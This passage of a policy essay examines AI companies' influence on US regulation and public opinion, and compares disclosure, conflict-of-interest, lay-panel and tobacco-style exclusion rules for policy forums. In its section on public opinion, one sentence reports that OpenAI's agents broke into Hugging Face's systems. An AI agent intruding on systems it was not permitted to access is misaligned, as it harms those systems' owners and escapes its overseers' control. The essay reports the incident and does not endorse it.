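Competition with China could have produced the same federal policy without the industry's influence. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Slightly fewer than half of adults call competition with China highly important, compared with about eight in ten for human control. The effect of this competition is hard to separate from the industry's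 influence, though, because Leading the Future also argues that regulation helps China. Trump could have reached that view on his own, or company executives could have helped to persuade him.

Party politics also matters. A president can veto a bill that most voters want, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Voters had little reason to punish either party for the lack of a law. When AP-NORC asked which party they trusted to handle AI well, 39% said neither, 23% said the Democrats and 21% said the Republicans. If Congress fails to agree, the fallback, in Romer and Rosenthal's terms, is no federal rule, so anyone who prefers that outcome only has to prevent agreement.

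The AI companies also disagree with one another in public. In explaining how OpenAI and Anthropic differ on strict safeguards, Sam Altman has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces much of the campaign spending to such divisions within the industry. Companies cannot easily keep a subject off the agenda while they are paying for advertisements against each other about it.

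Rival companies can still leave out the same risks. Almost none of the companies in *Unmitigated?* acknowledged the risk that AI will concentrate power in the hands of those who control it, or that developers will race at the expense of safety, although experts judged both risks to be among the most severe. A public argument between Anthropic and OpenAI over how strictly to regulate models could leave little room for the question of whether either company should have so much power. Others did raise that question in 2026, including the groups that attacked industry-friendly candidates. Those groups drew support from teachers' unions and technology workers.

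Events have probably influenced opinion as well. By the time of the AP-NORC poll, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and many towns were arguing about a proposed data centre. People notice higher electricity bills themselves, whatever conferences discuss and whichever experts newspapers quote. They depend far more on companies and reporters to learn about incidents inside companies, as with the Axios report on employees' fears about unreleased models.

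### What the gap can and cannot prove

If companies wanted the public to be relaxed about AI and opposed to regulation, they have failed so far, which is evidence against the strongest claims about their control of public debate. Their control of forums may still have affected opinion. Nobody knows what the public would have thought if other people had run the forums, and support for federal regulation might have been, for example, 75% instead of 57%.

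It's also possible that the public followed a different part of the industry's agenda. By September 2026, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Someone who accepts the first group of critics' account could therefore see majority support for a pause as a success for the industry. The timing is some evidence against this reading, since large majorities wanted regulators involved by May 2025, but company leaders had been warning of extinction since 2023. The public's concerns also go well beyond the warnings of catastrophe those critics have in mind. About as many adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

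The lack of binding federal rules does not prove that the industry controlled policy, either. Governments often fail to do what majorities tell pollsters they want, especially when few people vote on the issue. Companies may have persuaded a few officials in private but failed to persuade the public, or Trump may have made up his own mind about China. Either would explain the gap between public opinion and policy.

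The new Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027, offers a test of whether industry control of forums explains the earlier inaction. Hashim expects it to pass a strong bill early in the year, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. If it does so while the same companies still dominate the same conferences and news stories, party control will look like a better explanation. The test is only partial, because the election may also have made lawmakers less afraid of the industry's money. Trump could still veto the bill. Records of who met him beforehand and what they asked for would then be more informative than another poll.

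## Rules meant to keep forums open

Disclosure rules are the mildest kind. They create a public record of, for example, who met a president or who paid for a speaker's flight. Companies keep whatever control they had, but that control becomes easier to document and listeners have a chance to allow for it. Stronger rules, which usually cost more, limit who may judge the evidence, who gets a seat and, at the extreme, who may attend.

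### Naming the delegates at climate talks

Corporate Europe Observatory's *UN Climate treaty participants required to disclose industry ties* (2023) reports that in June 2023 the organisers of the UN's annual climate conferences, known as COPs, required all participants to state their affiliation for the first time. According to the National Observer, participants could also explain their relationship to whoever had nominated them, and the participant list would flag those who declined. Campaigners complained that nobody had to say who was paying.

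The UN climate secretariat partly addressed this complaint at COP30, held in Brazil in 2025. UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process* explains that observers can now name their funders or refuse, and the published list shows any refusal. But the secretariat asks only observers and holders of "global climate action" badges, not members of government delegations. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, found that nearly 70% of the 1,773 fossil fuel lobbyists at COP29 had come in state delegations, so the same question would have missed most of them.

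Published participant lists let outsiders count industry delegates, but the results depend on who is included. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, found 1,602 fossil fuel lobbyists at COP30, or 4% of participants (The Wire). For COP31, held in Türkiye in November 2026, it counted only companies and associations with poor scores for their climate lobbying. Its *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) lists 103 such groups, with about 500 delegates if nobody appears under two types of badge. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) gives a total of 92,000 people registered, so these delegates made up roughly 0.5%. The lower percentage doesn't show that fewer lobbyists attended, because the coalition had changed what it counted.

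Publicity seems to change the behaviour of some governments. Before COP31, campaigners named Italy, France and Belgium as the EU countries that brought the most fossil fuel lobbyists, and asked their ministers to stop. *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026) reports that France brought 17, down from 22, and that Belgium left out two well-known gas companies, but Italy brought 50, up from 12. The headline therefore overstates the improvement, since the combined total for Italy and France rose from 34 to 67.

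The European Commission had already stopped bringing such delegates, but Transparency International's *COP Talks* identified 63 people with fossil fuel links in the COP30 delegations of nine EU countries. Governments can also hand out "overflow" badges in addition to places on their official delegations, and Sabido says these badges give access to private negotiating spaces.

Organizers can also stop disclosing which companies delegates work for. In October 2026 the UN's biodiversity convention removed company names from the list of 9,300 delegates to its summit in Armenia. Sherrington, Carlile and Wear (2026), in *UN Fails to Disclose Company Names on Biodiversity Summit Delegates List*, still found people from Shell, Bayer and other large companies by matching names against earlier lists. This method misses anyone attending for the first time.

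Even complete disclosure may not protect an audience. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and listeners did not discount the advice enough. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence, although one said American lobbying and foreign-agent laws work because the government enforces them strictly.

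### Who may judge the evidence

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assesses whether substances can cause cancer. Members of the working group, who write the assessment and reach the verdict, must be free of relevant conflicts of interest. Someone who has essential knowledge but also a conflict can attend the meeting as an "invited specialist", who contributes expertise but may not write about the cancer data or take part in the verdict. Companies and campaign groups can send observers, who may speak only when the chair allows it.

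IARC's rule allows a company's evidence to be considered but excludes the company from the judgement. It does not govern which question the panel answers. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer, not how many cancers ordinary use will cause, and even an expert panel with no conflicts of interest can still mislead people who confuse the two.

Conflicts of interest can also come from industry's opponents. An invited specialist at IARC's 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate worked part-time for an environmental group, and soon afterwards became a paid consultant to law firms suing over the product. The specialist had no part in the verdict, which is how the rule should work, but these ties gave critics a reason to distrust the result.

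Removing people with conflicts of interest may change fewer decisions than expected. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the 221 meetings, but excluding the votes of everyone with a conflict would not have reversed the result of any vote they studied. Either the money had little effect, or it had already influenced the field from which the other members came, a problem that a conflict rule cannot correct.

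In AI, a strict rule could also leave very few experts. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described standing at FAccT, the conference on algorithmic harms, in a circle of people who were very critical of corporate influence. When someone asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, a large share said they had. IARC's separate role for invited specialists would be useful here because such people could explain how a system works without voting on whether it is safe enough.

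### Seats, fares and time

Reserving places for civil society lets more groups attend and widens the range of questions raised. Without reserved places, access can be slow. UNFCCC's *How to obtain observer status* warns that, with current resources, the secretariat would take a few years to assess a new organisation's application. A company that wants to attend sooner can ask a friendly government for an overflow badge.

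Small organisations need money as well as an invitation to take part. Since 1985 a UN fund has paid for Indigenous representatives to travel to some UN meetings, and the EU funds four organisations that take part in its technical standards work. This funding makes it possible for them to attend, but their influence on a text is much harder to measure than their attendance.

An organizer can also satisfy the rule by inviting a mild or poorly prepared critic, much as Google planned to do at its competition conference. Letting unions, patient groups and others choose their own speakers would prevent this, though someone would still have to decide which groups get a place.

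An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that "the very early stage", before anyone has drafted a law, may be the most important because it fixes the framing. They propose giving people outside industry more access at that stage, but accept that wider consultation can slow policy down while AI keeps changing.

### Public money and public computers

Independent research funding acts earlier, by affecting which findings exist to be shared. Wei and colleagues recommend public computing, non-industry funding for academics and auditors, and access to data. They also want the government to have more technical staff, so that officials depend less on companies to explain the technology.

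In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and models. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donated much of the pilot's computing power. A researcher who used it to avoid relying on one company's grant could therefore still depend on donations from the industry.

How a public funder chooses its projects also matters. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, public money made things worse when the funder rewarded researchers for work that industry had paid for. Even a funder that chose projects well and had its own computers would lack the companies' records of how people use their products. Laws requiring access to those records may therefore help research on everyday harms as much as money would.

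### Asking people chosen by lot

Denmark developed consensus conferences, in which lay people rather than experts set the questions about a new technology. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body, convened panels of about fifteen people, who spent two weekends learning about the technology and writing their questions. They had a say in which experts would answer, questioned those experts in public and then wrote a report. Because the panel set the questions, companies could give evidence but could not choose its subject.

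The first conference was on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Its panel opposed public funding for the genetic modification of animals, and parliament left such work out of its first biotechnology research programme. This is one of the clearest cases of a lay panel's conclusion reaching policy, though parliament might have decided the same way without it. In the early 2010s the Danish state stopped funding the Board, which carried on as a private foundation, but a forum that depends on government funding can disappear when the government loses interest.

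Larger citizens' assemblies have had mixed results. In Ireland, 99 people chosen to reflect the population recommended replacing the constitutional ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in the 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on an assembly's climate proposals "without filter". Its 150 members produced 149 proposals, but the government dropped or weakened many of them, and in 2021 the members rated the government's handling of their work 3.3 out of 10. British Columbia's assembly proposed a new voting system in 2004, which won 57.7% of the vote in a referendum but failed because the government had set the threshold at 60%.

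Choosing members by lot makes it hard to fill an assembly with supporters, but the convener usually keeps other powers. A government that convenes one, for example, can set the question, appoint the organisers who choose the experts, and decide what happens to the conclusions. In November 2023 the group Connected by Data brought eleven randomly selected people to events held around the Bletchley AI summit. They could discuss what they heard, but no government had agreed to act on their conclusions.

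### Keeping the tobacco industry out

The strongest rule in wide use is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005. It requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". *Norms, rules and policy tools* recounts that the member countries unanimously adopted guidelines for applying it in 2008.

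Under the guidelines, officials may deal with the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, and must do so openly. They should also reject partnerships and non-binding agreements, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *WHO FCTC Overview Guidelines 2026* (2026). These limits give companies fewer chances to influence the agenda, because they cannot sponsor a meeting, join a delegation or offer a voluntary code in place of a law.

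Most governments have applied only a few of the Article 5.3 recommendations. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, checked 155 countries against 24 of them. Two-thirds of the countries said they had acted on Article 5.3, but the average country had carried out only 16% of the 24, or about four, mostly through existing laws on subjects such as political donations. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because governments' reports were often poor and few officials answered the researchers' emails.

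The gaps leave obvious ways around the rule. Measures passed because of the treaty usually cover only the health ministry, so a tobacco company can approach the finance ministry instead, perhaps with an offer to help fight cigarette smuggling. It can also send a third party, since few measures explicitly mention them. Fooks and colleagues add that where officials avoid the industry by habit rather than by law, the company can wait for new officials.

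More recent evidence from India shows how a rule can fail inside a government that has adopted it. Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization - Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Article 5.3*, held discussions with 258 officials and civil society representatives in 17 states. In nine states, the people who knew about the policy were mainly health officials. One participant said the order had gone to every district magistrate but only five had passed it on to other departments. Only six or seven states had an active oversight committee (the paper's text and table give different counts).

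Participants still thought the policies had reduced visible interference and helped some agencies refuse the industry's money. However, two-thirds of the participants worked for the governments concerned, and interference can become less visible without becoming less common.

Protection can also weaken over time. In the Global Tobacco Index (2025), which civil society groups compile, scores worsened in 46 of 90 countries and improved in 34 since the previous edition. New Zealand fell from second place to 53rd in two years, partly because it repealed a law meant to create a smoke-free generation (RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025)). Because the index counts such repeals, it cannot be used as an independent test of whether keeping the industry out leads to better laws.

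The tobacco rule has had a more visible effect on delegations. *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dorotheo, 2015) found that most of the seven Southeast Asian governments it studied kept tobacco representatives out of their delegations to the treaty's meetings. At COP31, by contrast, countries' official negotiating delegations included 31 people from the groups that Kick Big Polluters Out had singled out for their lobbying.

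### How far the tobacco rule fits AI

Article 5.3 is based on what guidance for Nordic officials, published by the Norwegian government, describes as a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and public health. Few people would accept the same premise for AI. A health ministry wants the tobacco industry to sell fewer cigarettes because they kill people who use them as intended, but a government may want a hospital to use more AI, as long as it works.

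AI companies also hold much of the knowledge that regulators need. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Article 5.3 permits necessary contact and a government can order a company to hand over test results without making it a partner. But orders work badly when officials don't know what to ask for, and a regulator that has never trained a large model may need an engineer to tell it which test is missing.

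Some AI companies ask for regulation, but that does not clearly distinguish them from tobacco companies. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco, and its rivals complained that the law would protect its market share. Even a sincere request for rules may deserve as much scrutiny as opposition to them.

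Defining the industry would also be difficult. A rule covering only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would miss their investors and trade associations, but one covering every company with an interest in AI would exclude most large employers.

Parts of the tobacco rule could apply to technology even without the rule's premise. Publishing all contacts, covering every ministry and barring company money from official meetings are justified as long as the interests of companies and the public sometimes differ. The advice to reject non-binding agreements is harder to apply, because it would have ruled out the White House Accord but also the safety commitments made in Seoul, which may have been better than nothing.

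None of this would restrain a government that shares the companies' aims. Austin quotes an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating several AI companies at the time, as saying "We need to win this SI race absolutely". (SI stands for superintelligence.)

### Separation or supervised participation

Birhane and colleagues draw on the tobacco experience to argue for separating public and private interests, with binding rules for contact between government and industry. They also want people to declare conflicts of interest in rule-making, and at conferences and in journals that deal with AI's effects on society. They expect governments that companies already heavily influence to resist such rules, so they look to protests, lawsuits and organised campaigns to force change. They accept that similar campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies have often fallen short.

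Wei and colleagues put more emphasis on strengthening counterweights to industry, through watchdogs, public advocates and independent reviews of new rules. The Center on International Cooperation most readily accepts companies' presence, with defined roles and outside checks.

The three proposals overlap on disclosure and clear rules for contact, but they would work differently if outside checks were weak. Supervised participation would then amount to ordinary access with better records, whereas separation would still keep companies away from the drafting. But if officials know too little, separation may produce a rule that companies can satisfy without making anything safer. The choice is therefore awkward for a government with few technical staff, which needs the companies' help more than other governments do but is less able to check it.

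Excluding companies from public meetings can also move the conversation into private ones. An executive barred from a panel may still have dinner with the minister, without critics to respond or journalists to report what is said. A rule that covers only public events could therefore leave the public knowing less about what companies tell officials than it would without the rule.

Every rule that calls for independent people also gives power to whoever selects them. Suppose a convener has 40 qualified candidates with no company ties, 10 of whom think a product's risks are minor. The convener can fill a five-person panel entirely from those 10. Choosing at random from all 40 would produce such a panel less than once in 2,000 tries, but the convener could no longer match the members' skills to the subject. Publishing the list of candidates and the reasons for each choice would be a reasonable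 compromise.

### One panel, six rules

Suppose a summit plans a one-hour panel on AI in hospitals. Four executives from companies that sell diagnostic software speak for 12 minutes each. A moderator who works for the sponsor asks questions for the other 12 and then drafts recommendations for the health minister. The table shows what each rule would change on its own:

| Rule | What changes | What remains possible |
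|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The programme names the sponsor and what each speaker sells | The same four people speak for the same 48 minutes |
| Conflict-of-interest rule | Three people with no stake in the software write the recommendations | The convener may choose three people who already like it |
| Reserved places and paid travel | A patients' group and a nurses' union each choose a speaker; with six speakers at eight minutes each, the companies' time falls to 32 minutes | The moderator may direct the hard questions elsewhere |
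| Public research money | A university team presents a test that no company paid for | The companies may refuse access to their newest software |
| Lay panel | Fifteen people chosen by lot write the questions beforehand | The minister may ignore the answers |
| Exclusion | The executives send written evidence, which the organisers publish | The executives may meet the minister privately |

If the first five rules were applied together, the four executives might have five minutes each, the university team ten, and the patients' and nurses' speakers eight each, leaving 14 minutes for the lay panel's questions. Companies would then have a third of the hour instead of four-fifths. The lay panel might ask who pays when the software misses a tumour, which none of the executives had a reason to raise. The organisers would have to pay for the lay panel's preparation and the extra travel, and the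 executives would have less time to explain how the software works. The minister's office would also need to publish details of any meeting with the executives that evening, including what they asked for.
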